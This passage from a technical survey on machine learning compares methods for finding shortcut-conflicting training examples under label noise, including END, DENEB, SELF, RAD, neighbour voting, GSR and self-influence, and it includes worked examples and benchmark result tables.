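Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure collapse under label noise because a wrong label raises an example's loss. Two methods from 2022 avoid this by ignoring the given label when they choose which examples to emphasise. They are END (entropy-based debiasing), by Oh and colleagues, and DENEB (denoising after entropy-based debiasing), by Ahn and Yun. Both rank examples by predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are. With p(c) for the probability of class c,

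H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over all classes

With two classes, entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class and reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), when it assigns each class a probability of one half.

Suppose a model relies mostly on the background but has also learned a little about birds. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Image | Given label | Probability of "waterbird" | Loss | Entropy |
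|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Waterbird | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Waterbird on water | Landbird (wrong) | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| Waterbird on land | Waterbird | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Waterbird on land | Landbird (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The mislabeled waterbird on water has by far the highest loss, but its entropy is as low as that of a correctly labeled one. A wrong label changes the sign of the margin but not its size, and with two classes entropy depends only on the size.

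Entropy works here only because the model is uncertain about the waterbird on land. A model that used only the background would give that image a "waterbird" probability of perhaps 0.02. The loss on that image would be 3.91, but the entropy would be 0.10, the same as for the aligned images. An entropy-based method therefore needs a model that is confident when background and bird match and uncertain when they don't.

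### How END builds its flagged set

END has four steps:

1. Train an identification model with a loss that resists wrong labels, plus a penalty on confident predictions.
2. Add random noise to every parameter update, save copies of the network at intervals, and average their outputs.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged prediction for each training example, and flag the examples with the highest entropy.
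4. Add many copies of the flagged examples to the training data, and train a second model on the result with standard training.

The loss in step 1 is the mean absolute error, which is twice generalized cross-entropy at q = 1. With c for the strength of the penalty, the model minimises

2 − 2 · p(y) − c · H

Oh and colleagues set c to 0.3 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on CelebA.

The choice of loss matters when labels are noisy. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and the model cannot tell from an aligned image whether its label is one of them. Ordinary cross-entropy is then lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.7. An easy waterbird on water would have an entropy of 0.61, too close to the maximum to distinguish it from a conflicting image. With the mean absolute error and c = 0.3, the best probability is 0.93 and the entropy is only 0.24. The penalty is meant to stop the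 model from becoming just as certain about conflicting images.

Step 2 uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which samples many plausible settings of a network's weights with little computation. On Waterbirds, the identification model trains for 50 epochs and END saves a copy every five. If half the copies give an image a 95% chance of being a waterbird and the other half give it 5%, their average is 50%, even though each copy is confident.

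To set the cut-off in step 3, Oh and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution to the entropies and flag the examples in its upper tail. A Gamma distribution has no upper limit, but entropy with two classes can't exceed 0.69. If the entropies had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a 1% cut-off would be at about 1.0, so END would flag nothing. The rule therefore depends on most examples having low entropy. Step 4 adds 100 copies of the flagged set on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.

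### What the theorem covers

Oh and colleagues motivate END with a theorem about a linear model. The theorem assumes two equally common classes and d features, each with two possible values. The features are independent within each class, and each gives some information about the class without determining it. Labels flip at random with a probability η below one half, and the model is the least-squares fit to unlimited data. If d is large enough, nearly all the examples with the highest entropy have unusually few of the features typical of their true class.

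Random label flips don't change the entropy ranking because they multiply every coefficient in the fitted model by the same factor, 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels flipped. At 30% noise, all scores shrink to 40% of their size without noise, which makes the model less certain about every example. Wrong labels are then no more common among the high-entropy examples than in the data as a whole.

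The paper calls a weighted count of typical features a spurious cue score. But the score counts every informative feature, including the core ones, so a cormorant with its head tucked away would also score low. This means the theorem supports using entropy to find atypical examples, which may be atypical for reasons other than conflict with a shortcut. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, which rules out memorisation, the main difficulty in practice.

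### Results with flipped labels

Oh and colleagues ran END in the experiment where Just Train Twice collapsed. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.8% (93.4%) | 84.2% (91.4%) | 83.2% (88.7%) | 81.8% (85.4%) |
| CelebA | 82.6% (88.9%) | 79.7% (89.3%) | 81.1% (90.1%) | 77.8% (89.2%) |

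On clean Waterbirds labels, Just Train Twice scored 84.6%, slightly better than END, but the difference is smaller than the variation between Just Train Twice's runs. Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains on group labels from the validation set, did better than END on clean labels and on Waterbirds with 10% noise, but worse in the other noisy settings.

END avoids the reversed shortcut because its weights don't depend on the label. At 30% noise, about 70% of the labels are correct in both the flagged and unflagged images. Copying the flagged images 100 times doesn't change that ratio, so no upweighting factor can make the wrong label outweigh the correct one. The second model still trains on the wrong labels in the flagged set, which may partly explain why average accuracy on Waterbirds falls by eight points.

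On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, minority images made up at most about 30% of the set END flagged, compared with 5% of the data. If noise affects minority images as much as others, at most 21% of the flagged set is correctly labeled minority images. At the same noise level, they make up 11% of the idealised error set of a model that predicts from the background. The two sets differ more in wrong labels, which make up 89% of the error set and about 30% of END's. The END paper doesn't report recall. Kumar's blurring test, which also ignores the given label, had a precision of 36.6%, but on clean labels.

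Oh and colleagues also removed parts of the identification model and measured worst-group accuracy at 30% noise:

| Identification model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| Without the confidence penalty | 57.0% | 75.7% |
| Without the mean absolute error | 45.9% | 61.8% |
| Without either | 71.6% | 61.1% |

Selecting by entropy did far better than Just Train Twice even without either component, so ignoring the label accounts for most of the difference. But on Waterbirds, using only one of the two components was worse than using neither, so the method is sensitive to its settings, and Oh and colleagues used validation group labels to select their models.

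On the Davis drug-binding data, END replaces entropy over classes with the variation between the saved copies' predictions. The worst group's error fell from 0.860 to 0.785, but the standard deviations were 0.14 and 0.07, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

In 2026, Jo and colleagues noted that END requires two full training runs and tends to perform worse on clean data. At 30% noise, their method reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. They did not rerun END, and their weights rely on correctly labeled validation images from the minority groups.

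### Mislabeled species

Random label flips are a favourable test for entropy, and the mislabeled species in Waterbirds are a harder one. Most of the meadowlarks labeled as waterbirds are probably on water, where their loss is low. But each image still shows a landbird on water, so its entropy may well be high.

If all three mislabeled species are in the training set, they contribute about 68 such images, compared with 184 correctly labeled images of landbirds on water. If both kinds were flagged at the same rate, 27% of those flagged would have wrong labels. Just Train Twice would skip most of these 68 images, whereas END could copy them 100 times. But if the network has learned to classify meadowlarks as waterbirds, it will be confident about them and END will not flag them. Oh and colleagues did not break down the flagged images by species.

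### Debiasing first, denoising second

DENEB also uses entropy, but adds a method for handling wrong labels at the end. It has three stages:

1. Train a biased model, which Ahn and Yun call the prejudice model, on all the data for 5 or 10 epochs. Before each later epoch, fit a mixture of bell curves to the losses, and train only on examples that probably belong to the low-loss part.
2. Compute the entropy of the prejudice model's prediction for every training example, including those it no longer trains on. Draw examples for the final model with a probability proportional to their entropy.
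3. Train the final model on these draws with a loss or procedure designed for noisy labels. Generalized cross-entropy worked best.

The first stage uses the given labels only to choose which examples the prejudice model learns from. It tends to exclude both mislabeled and conflicting examples, so the model has little chance to memorise either. When the model scores a red zero labeled 7, colour and shape both indicate a zero, so entropy is low. For a green zero, colour indicates a seven and shape a zero, so the model is less certain and entropy is higher. Ahn and Yun's histograms show that entropy separates conflicting examples from those that fit the shortcut, but barely separates mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones. Mislabeled conflicting examples therefore gain weight too, and the third stage has to limit their effect.

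The case for this order rests on Ahn and Yun's test of label-noise filters, in which correctly labeled conflicting examples disappeared along with the mislabeled ones. They write that they used five filters but name only four:

- the area under the margin;
- Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other;
- DivideMix, which treats high-loss examples as unlabeled;
- f-DivideMix, a variant that selects examples by their features.

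The fifth may be Co-teaching+, since the appendix links to its code.

Ahn and Yun then repeated the test after multiplying the loss on every conflicting example by 50. The networks learned these examples early, so their losses fell and the filters kept them while still removing mislabeled examples. This explains why emphasis should come before filtering, but it isn't usable as a method because it requires knowing which examples conflict with the shortcut. Ahn and Yun also counted the surviving examples in this test without measuring the accuracy of a model trained in the opposite order. Separately, they followed several debiasing methods with several label-noise methods on Colored MNIST, and DENEB's weights gave the best result in every pairing.

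Correcting labels first can also fail when the errors are concentrated in the minority. Jo and colleagues tested KNN-RAD, a 2024 method that corrects labels based on similar examples and then refits the network's last layer. When the share of wrong labels in the two Waterbirds minority groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Entropy would not help at 60% either, because most of the minority labels it emphasised would be wrong.

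### DENEB's results

Ahn and Yun tested DENEB on the same noisy datasets as Just Train Twice, again measuring accuracy on test data without the shortcut correlation.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Standard training | Generalized cross-entropy alone | Best label-noise method | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting | 9% | 39.2% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 91.8% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting | 45% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 94.6% |
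| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting | 9% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% conflicting | 45% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 35.3% |
| BAR | 8% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 71.4% | 68.5% | 72.2% | 75.2% |

The first row most clearly supports DENEB's order. Generalized cross-entropy alone gives half the accuracy of standard training, because it ignores the rare conflicting digits along with the mislabeled ones. The same loss helps once entropy-based sampling has made the conflicting digits common. Unlike END, DENEB achieved its results without validation group labels.

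On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting examples, the gain was only 0.6 points. One possible reason is the temperature τ, by which DENEB divides the model's scores before computing entropy. Tuning selected τ = 10 for this dataset. If an image's top class leads the other nine by 10 points, DENEB would draw an image with equal scores for all ten classes about 500 times as often at τ = 1, but only 3% more often at τ = 10. The final model may therefore have trained on samples drawn almost uniformly. Tuning could have favoured such a setting because Ahn and Yun's validation data contained the shortcut, so a model that kept using it would do well.

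### Mislabeled images with high entropy

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*. They flipped 10% to 50% of the labels in three medical datasets: skin lesions (ISIC), retinal photographs (DeepDRiD) and prostate tissue (PANDA). Early in training, correctly labeled and mislabeled images had similar entropy. Later, entropy fell for the correctly labeled images but stayed high for the mislabeled ones.

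High entropy was still a poor way to find the wrong labels. The entropy curve of a mole mislabeled as a melanoma was almost the same as that of a correctly labeled mole that was hard to learn. Li and colleagues therefore brought the given label back in. Their signed entropy integral adds an image's entropy at every epoch where the prediction matches the label and subtracts it where it doesn't:

SEI = Σ sₜ · Hₜ, where sₜ is 1 if the prediction at epoch t matches the given label and −1 if it doesn't

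A low total indicates a wrong label. The table compares F1 scores for finding the mislabeled images with and without the sign. Most of the wrong labels were ones that a reference network tended to confuse with the right ones. The last row follows from the definition of F1.

| Dataset | 10% noise, without sign | 10% noise, with sign | 50% noise, without sign | 50% noise, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
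| ISIC | 35.3% | 47.8% | 63.7% | 79.9% |
| DeepDRiD | 42.9% | 46.6% | 61.1% | 73.0% |
| PANDA | 51.8% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 81.9% |
| Flagging every image | 18.2% | 18.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

At 50% noise, entropy without the sign did no better than flagging every image.

Memorisation can explain why these results differ from those of END and DENEB. At first, a network predicts a mislabeled image's true class, and the prediction's entropy is as low as for similar images. As the network starts to fit the wrong label, its prediction shifts from the true class to the wrong one. Entropy rises during this shift and falls again only once the network has memorised the label. Oh and colleagues warned of this effect in 2022. Their loss function slows memorisation, and DENEB stops training on most of the mislabeled examples. Li and colleagues, by contrast, trained on every image for 150 epochs.

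Entropy is most useful for finding minority examples when the shortcut is strong and the network hasn't yet memorised the wrong labels. In Colored MNIST, colour makes a network confident about nearly every aligned digit, so a mislabeled aligned digit starts with very low entropy. Skin lesions offer no such easy clue. Melanomas can look like harmless moles, so a network may be uncertain about many lesions whatever their labels.

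The data in the 2026 study contain no planted shortcut, and the signed version could fail badly on data that do. In the invented Waterbirds example, the mislabeled waterbird on water would contribute −0.10 per epoch and the correctly labeled waterbird on land would contribute −0.67, because the model predicts the other class for both but is much more confident about the mislabeled one. The score would then rank the correct label as more suspicious than the wrong one.

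### Ambiguous examples

Ignoring the given label doesn't help with examples that have no clear label. If a person's hair is between blond and light brown, a good model should be uncertain, and entropy will be high whichever label the annotator chose. In CelebA, annotators disagree about blond hair far more often than blond men appear, so a high-entropy set could easily contain more images of borderline hair colours than of blond men. Upweighting these images is less harmful than upweighting clear errors, but it devotes much of the final model's training to distinctions that people can't make reliably. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguous labels and annotator disagreement from their study.

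Oh and colleagues suggest separating two sources of uncertainty in future work. Some uncertainty comes from the data and some from the model's own parameters, and the saved copies in END offer a way to estimate both. If one averages the copies' probabilities,

total entropy = average entropy of the copies + disagreement between the copies

For a truly ambiguous bird, every copy might give each class a probability of one half. The total entropy is then 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement between copies. For a waterbird in a forest, half the copies might predict from the bird and half from the background, each with 95% confidence. The total is again 0.69, but disagreement accounts for 0.49 of it. Flagging by disagreement would therefore select the waterbird and leave out the ambiguous bird. But it would miss the waterbird if every copy combined bird and background in the same way and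 gave the same uncertain prediction.

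## Retraining only the last layer on misclassified examples

END and DENEB train a whole second network on the reweighted data. Other methods keep the first network and refit only its last layer, the linear classifier that turns the network's features into class scores. This can be enough because a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the core feature too, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Deep feature reweighting, for example, corrects those weights by refitting the last layer on group-balanced data.

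Refitting a linear classifier takes little compute, and it also makes example weights more effective. As Qiao and colleagues point out, a large network can fit every training example regardless of the weights, so weighted training may produce much the same model as standard training. A regularised linear classifier can't fit every example, so it favours those with more weight.

Refitting the last layer works best on examples that the network hasn't trained on. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) refitted it with balanced classes on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 61.9% when they used the training comments, barely above the original network's 60.2%, and 77.9% when they used held-out comments. Held-out data also make early stopping unnecessary, because the network can't have memorised the minority examples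 in them. But it can't have memorised their wrong labels either, so if it predicts well, nearly all the mislabelled examples will be among its errors.

### SELF: the highest losses or the most disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues' method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), uses half of a benchmark's validation set as held-out data. That half ranges from 600 images on Waterbirds to 41,231 sentence pairs on MultiNLI. SELF scores every held-out example and fine-tunes the last layer on the n highest-scoring ones, with balanced classes. The researchers tried n = 20, 100 and 500, and chose between them using group labels on the other half of the validation set.

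One version of SELF scores examples by their loss and keeps those the network fits worst. Another scores them by how much the trained network disagrees with a second model, which is either an early-stopped copy or the same network with parts of its last layer randomly switched off (dropout). This disagreement doesn't depend on the given labels, so the second version needs labels only for the n examples it keeps.

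A simple model shows why disagreement should pick out conflicting examples. Suppose two models use the same features and differ only in how they divide a fixed total weight between the core feature and the shortcut. Let c and s be the values of these features, positive when they indicate a waterbird, and let β₁ and β₂ be the two models' shortcut weights. Then

difference between the models' scores = |β₁ − β₂| · |c − s|

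For a waterbird on water with c = 3 and s = 2, the last factor is 1. For a waterbird on land, s is −2 and the factor is 5. The models therefore disagree five times as much about the conflicting image, whichever model relies more on the shortcut. Not having to know which model that is helps on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early-stopped model was not the more biased one, contrary to what Just Train Twice assumes.

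The table shows LaBonte and colleagues' worst-group accuracy on clean labels. In brackets is the share of selected examples from the worst groups: both conflicting groups on Waterbirds, blond men on CelebA, toxic comments that mention an identity on CivilComments, and non-contradictions with a negation word on MultiNLI.

| Held-out examples used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
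| All, with balanced classes | 92.6% (50%) | 73.7% (1%) | 80.4% (7%) | 64.7% (2%) |
| Random n | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss | 92.6% (45%) | 83.0% (25%) | 62.7% (51%) | 72.2% (4%) |
| Highest loss, early-stopped network | 92.2% (45%) | 80.4% (7%) | 65.8% (37%) | 73.3% (20%) |
| Most disagreement, dropout | 92.3% (55%) | 85.7% (13%) | 69.9% (13%) | 68.7% (3%) |
| Most disagreement, early-stopped network | 93.0% (67%) | 83.9% (2%) | 79.1% (24%) | 70.7% (4%) |
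| Balanced groups (deep feature reweighting) | 92.4% (50%) | 87.0% (25%) | 81.8% (25%) | 70.8% (33%) |

Retraining on a larger share of minority examples doesn't reliably give a better classifier. On CivilComments, selecting the highest-loss examples gave the largest minority share but the lowest accuracy. On CelebA, selecting examples by disagreement with the early-stopped network gave 83.9% accuracy with a set that was only 2% blond men, and even random selection came within three points of selecting the highest-loss examples. Much of the gain seems to come from balancing the classes and, on Waterbirds, from the balanced backgrounds in the held-out images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* supports this reading, finding that refitting the last layer didn't improve on standard training when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data.

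After fine-tuning on the highest-loss examples, the classifier still misclassified more than 99% of them on CivilComments and MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the examples can't be fitted without changing the features. The choice of settings may also have contributed. If training on these examples was harmful, selecting for worst-group accuracy would favour a learning rate so small that the last layer hardly changed. The worst-group accuracy of 62.7% on CivilComments is consistent with this, as it is close to the original network's 60.2%.

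### RAD: the errors of a deliberately simple classifier

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, collect errors differently. Their method, regularized annotation of domains (RAD), has three steps:

1. Compute the held-out examples' features with the trained network.
2. Fit a linear classifier to these features under a strong penalty, and flag every example it misclassifies.
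3. Fit a second linear classifier to all the held-out examples, counting each flagged one λ times.

With w for the classifier's weights and κ for the strength of the penalty, step 2 minimises

average loss + κ · Σ |wⱼ|

A strong ℓ1 penalty makes most of the weights exactly zero, so the classifier keeps only a few features that predict the label well in the biased data. Stromberg and colleagues expect these features to encode the shortcut. An ℓ2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. It made almost no difference on Waterbirds, perhaps because the background doesn't predict the label in the held-out images and so gives the classifier no shortcut to learn.

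Stromberg and colleagues compared RAD with other ways of refitting the last layer, again on clean labels:

| Refitting method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.4% | 44.3% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| Equal total weight for each class | 91.4% | 73.9% | 81.5% | 65.1% |
| SELF, highest loss | 92.8% | 83.5% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| RAD | 92.5% | 83.5% | 81.6% | 68.5% |
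| Equal total weight for each group | 90.9% | 86.1% | 81.1% | 74.3% |

RAD clearly improves on class weighting on CelebA and MultiNLI, but not on CivilComments. The SELF results come from a reimplementation, which didn't reproduce the 72.2% that LaBonte and colleagues report on MultiNLI. An appendix table in their paper lists 65% for the same version, so the lower figure may be more typical.

### Why label noise hurts SELF more than RAD

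The first RAD paper left the problem of wrong class labels to future work. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), Stromberg and colleagues flipped labels at random and reran RAD and SELF on features from a network trained on clean labels. On Waterbirds, RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.2% without noise to 79.3% at 10% noise, 50.7% at 20% and 19.5% at 30%. SELF's fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at 10% noise. On CelebA, RAD's worst-group accuracy was zero at 20% noise.

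Half of the CelebA validation set contains 9,934 images, of which 91 show blond men. Flipping 10% of the labels mislabels about 990 images and leaves about 82 images of blond men correctly labeled, so mislabeled images could outnumber these 82 in the error set by 12 to 1. Stromberg and colleagues found that RAD still flagged real minority examples as label noise increased, but that the number of mislabeled majority examples grew much faster.

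The upweighting factor λ probably matters too. With clean labels, the researchers tried values from 20 to 40 on CelebA, far above the inversion threshold of 4 at 20% noise. On Waterbirds, they tried values starting at 5, below the threshold of 9 at 10% noise. If they kept these ranges for noisy labels, this would help explain why RAD declined more gradually on Waterbirds.

SELF does worse because it ranks the errors. Suppose the network assigns a "waterbird" probability of 0.01 to an easily recognised landbird and 0.3 to a waterbird in a forest. If the landbird is mislabeled as a waterbird, its loss is 4.6, while the loss on the correctly labeled waterbird is 1.2. RAD flags both and gives them the same weight, but SELF ranks the mislabeled landbird first and may leave out the waterbird. The easier an image is to recognise, the higher its loss when its label is wrong, so mislabeled typical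 images fill the top of the ranking. RAD's second classifier also trains on all the correctly labeled examples, whereas SELF fine-tunes only on the selected ones. If nearly all of those have wrong labels, the classifier learns to reverse its predictions.

The size of the selected set should make a large difference. With 600 held-out images and 10% noise, about 60 labels are wrong, which could fill a set of 20 but make up at most 12% of a set of 500. The fall to 7.6% therefore suggests that SELF used a small set. Selecting by disagreement would probably be safer, since neither model's predictions depend on the held-out labels.

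A loss function that resists label noise doesn't solve the problem. Stromberg and colleagues tried one in RAD, and worst-group accuracy still fell sharply as noise increased. A robust identification model correctly predicts "landbird" for a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird. This prediction differs from the given label, so the image goes into the error set. The better the model resists noise, the more mislabeled images it puts there. Using a robust loss for the second classifier may not help either, because upweighting the error set can make the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones. A loss that discounts the labels with less total weight would then discount the correct ones.

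### Correcting labels by a vote among neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before building the error set. For each held-out example, they find the k nearest neighbours in the network's feature space and assign the label that most of them have. They can repeat the vote for several rounds, then run RAD or SELF on the corrected labels.

Suppose that all the neighbours belong to the example's true class and that each has a wrong label independently with probability η. For an odd k and two classes, the probability that the vote gives the wrong answer is

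P(wrong) = Σ (k choose j) · ηʲ · (1 − η)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j > k/2

| Neighbours | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

Higher noise thus requires more neighbours. On Waterbirds at 10% noise, voting followed by last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 79.3% for RAD and 7.6% for SELF without the vote. END reached 84.2% at the same noise rate, but it had to train its whole network on noisy labels, whereas the voting experiment started from features learned on clean labels. Voting still helped when Stromberg and colleagues used features from a network trained on noisy labels. They also used a clean validation set with group labels to choose the settings.

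The vote works only if each class forms tight clusters in feature space. At 20% noise, using many neighbours corrected most of the labels on CelebA and Waterbirds, but on Colored MNIST, accuracy fell as the number of neighbours grew. This version of Colored MNIST has two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. The features don't separate them cleanly, so a large neighbourhood can include many examples from the wrong class.

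### What voting does to isolated minority examples

The vote can also replace a correct label with a wrong one. If the network places a waterbird in a forest among landbirds in forests, the vote changes its label to "landbird". The shortcut predicts this new label, so the image drops out of the error set, and the second classifier trains on it with the wrong label. The label-noise filters that Ahn and Yun tested also lost conflicting examples, but they didn't turn them into training examples that support the shortcut.

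The results on clean labels don't test this, because Stromberg and colleagues fixed k at 1 when there was no noise. Waterbirds isn't a hard test at any noise level, because waterbirds on land aren't isolated in the held-out data. Half of the validation set has about 67 waterbirds on land, about 67 waterbirds on water, and about 233 landbirds on land. The imbalance is far greater in the training set.

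CelebA is more informative, with 91 blond men and about 4,140 non-blond men in the held-out half. RAD with voting still did well there at high noise rates, so the vote can't have removed all of the blond men's influence. This may be because a blond man's nearest neighbours are mostly blond women, who share his class label. Stromberg and colleagues tried voting on the shortcut labels too, but it worked less well, probably because the features cluster less tightly by shortcut than by class. That is reassuring for these networks, but a network that relies more on the shortcut might arrange its features differently. Counting how many correct minority labels the vote changes at each k would measure the damage directly.

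Voting also fails when neighbours share the same mistake, as they did when Jo and colleagues mislabeled 60% of the minority groups. The mislabeled species in Waterbirds may cause a similar problem, although the experiment treats the original labels as clean. The network learned its features from meadowlarks labeled as waterbirds, so it may place new meadowlarks among real waterbirds, whose votes would then confirm the wrong label.

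### Learning the weights from a small clean set

The 2025 method by Qiao and colleagues, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), doesn't build an error set. It holds out part of the training data, for example 10%, and learns a weight for each held-out example. Only a small, separate target set needs group labels. After training the network on the remaining data, GSR repeats four steps:

1. Fit the last layer to the held-out examples with their current weights.
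2. Measure the loss on each group in the target set.
3. Estimate how a little more weight on each held-out example would change these losses, giving most importance to the groups with high losses.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would reduce the losses and lower the others, but never below zero.

Step 3 uses an influence function, which estimates the effect of a small change in weight without refitting the classifier:

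influence of example i = −(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here L is the target loss, ℓᵢ is the loss on the example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative influence means more weight on the example would lower the target loss. Computing H for a whole network would take a great deal of computation, but it is feasible for the last layer. Leaving H out lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.5% to 79.4%, averaged over four datasets.

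Influence can separate a wrong label from a rare example because it has a direction. With two classes, features x, a label y of 0 or 1, and a predicted probability p for class 1, the gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ = (p − y) · x

For a waterbird in a forest with a predicted waterbird probability of p = 0.3, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights is −0.7x with the correct label and 0.3x with the wrong one. If training on the correctly labeled image would reduce the target loss, training on the same image with the wrong label would increase it. The loss has no direction and measures only how badly the prediction fits the label.

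This explains why GSR gave mislabeled minority examples weights near zero when Qiao and colleagues flipped held-out labels. An error set would usually miss these examples and leave them at full weight. The weights as a whole also shifted towards zero under noise, so the mislabeled majority examples that enter an error set in large numbers probably had little influence on GSR either.

On clean labels, GSR and deep feature reweighting, which trains directly on the group-labeled examples, both reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds. GSR scored lower on CelebA (87.0% vs. 88.3%) but higher on MultiNLI (78.5% vs. 74.7%) and the finer version of CivilComments (71.7% vs. 70.1%). GSR also gives different weights to examples within a group. One of its most heavily weighted Waterbirds images shows a waterbird on a background that mixes land and water, which a single background label describes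 poorly.

GSR depends on correct labels in the target set, because a wrong label would reverse that example's contribution. It also needs a separate validation set, because the weights can overfit the target set. Qiao and colleagues therefore recommend spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the target set.

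## When to measure: self-influence early, blurring at the end

Qiao and colleagues can separate wrong labels from rare examples because they measure each example's influence on a target set with group labels. Self-influence needs no target set, because it measures an example's influence on its own loss. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) used self-influence to look for shortcut-conflicting examples and found that it works best early in training. In an August 2026 report, Kumar looked for these examples by blurring the training images after the model had converged.

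### What self-influence estimates

Self-influence estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if researchers removed that example from the training set and trained the model again:

self-influence of example i = (∇ℓᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

This is GSR's influence formula with the example's own loss in place of the target loss and the sign reversed. H is again the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions (2025)* explains why mislabeled examples tend to score highly. The model could learn to predict a correct label from the other examples, but it has to adjust its parameters to fit a wrong label that few of them support. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions (2026)*, influence scores identified over 90% of the mislabeled digits in MNIST with less than 1% false positives, but they separated mislabeled examples less clearly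 on chest X-rays.

Jung and colleagues compute the score from the last layer only. With two classes, the gradient is again (p − y) · x, so

self-influence = (p − y)² · xᵀ H⁻¹ x

The first factor measures how badly the model fits the label, and the second measures how unusual the features are. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so self-influence is never negative. Its sign therefore can't show whether an example is helpful or harmful, as the sign of an influence score on a clean target set can.

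### Why a fully trained model gives low precision

Jung and colleagues ranked the training examples of several benchmarks by self-influence and flagged as many examples as there were conflicting ones. Precision was mostly below 25%, and recall was equally low because the flagged set was the same size as the set of conflicting examples.

They attribute this to a difference between the two kinds of example. A mislabeled example contradicts everything the model has learned about its class, whereas a seagull in a desert contradicts only what the model has learned about the background. The bird still looks like other seagulls, so once the model uses the bird as well as the background, those other examples support its label.

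There is good evidence that models learn to recognize the bird during standard training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), models trained on ordinary Waterbirds images classified birds on a plain grey background about as accurately as models trained only on birds with grey backgrounds.

But memorisation also weakens self-influence, including for mislabeled examples. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image models until they fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got 40% of the labels wrong, self-influence then separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of only 0.73 to 0.76. Wrong labels were much easier to find using an early checkpoint.

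The squared error accounts for both findings. Suppose that early in training a model gives the label "waterbird" a probability of 0.05 for a waterbird in a forest and 0.02 for a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird. The squared errors are then 0.90 and 0.96. Once the model has learned to use the bird, the probabilities might be 0.80 and 0.02, and the squared errors 0.04 and 0.96. If the model then memorises the wrong label, the squared error for the mislabeled landbird also falls sharply.

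### Measuring at epoch 5

The repair by Jung and colleagues, which they call bias-conditioned self-influence, has three parts:

1. Train the identification model for only five epochs, with generalized cross-entropy to strengthen its reliance on the shortcut.
2. Compute self-influence and take the 100 highest-scoring examples in each class.
3. Repeat this from two other random starting points, and keep only the examples that all three runs selected.

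They chose five epochs because earlier work had found that the main directions of a network's weights settle within 500 to 2,000 updates. If the batch size is the same, five epochs contain about eleven times as many updates on Colored MNIST as on Waterbirds. The exact choice seems to matter little, since final accuracy was similar from 3 to 11 epochs.

An appendix compares the new score with plain self-influence. Both are computed after five epochs, so the difference comes from the loss function. The new score raised precision from 31.9% to 92.1% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting examples, and from 20.2% to 50.5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 2%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5%, it lowered precision from 63.3% to 38.3%. The paper doesn't explain this reversal. The 63.3% looks out of place, because plain self-influence did far worse when conflicting examples were four times as common.

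Taking the intersection of three runs raises precision further but lowers recall. The table covers Corrupted CIFAR-10. The recall figures are calculated from the reported set sizes and precision, using a total of about 45,000 training images.

| Conflicting share | Precision, one run → three | Flagged images, one run → three | Recall, one run → three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.3% → 45.6% | 1,000 → 202 | 59% → 41% |
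| 1% | 24.9% → 68.2% | 1,000 → 267 | 55% → 40% |
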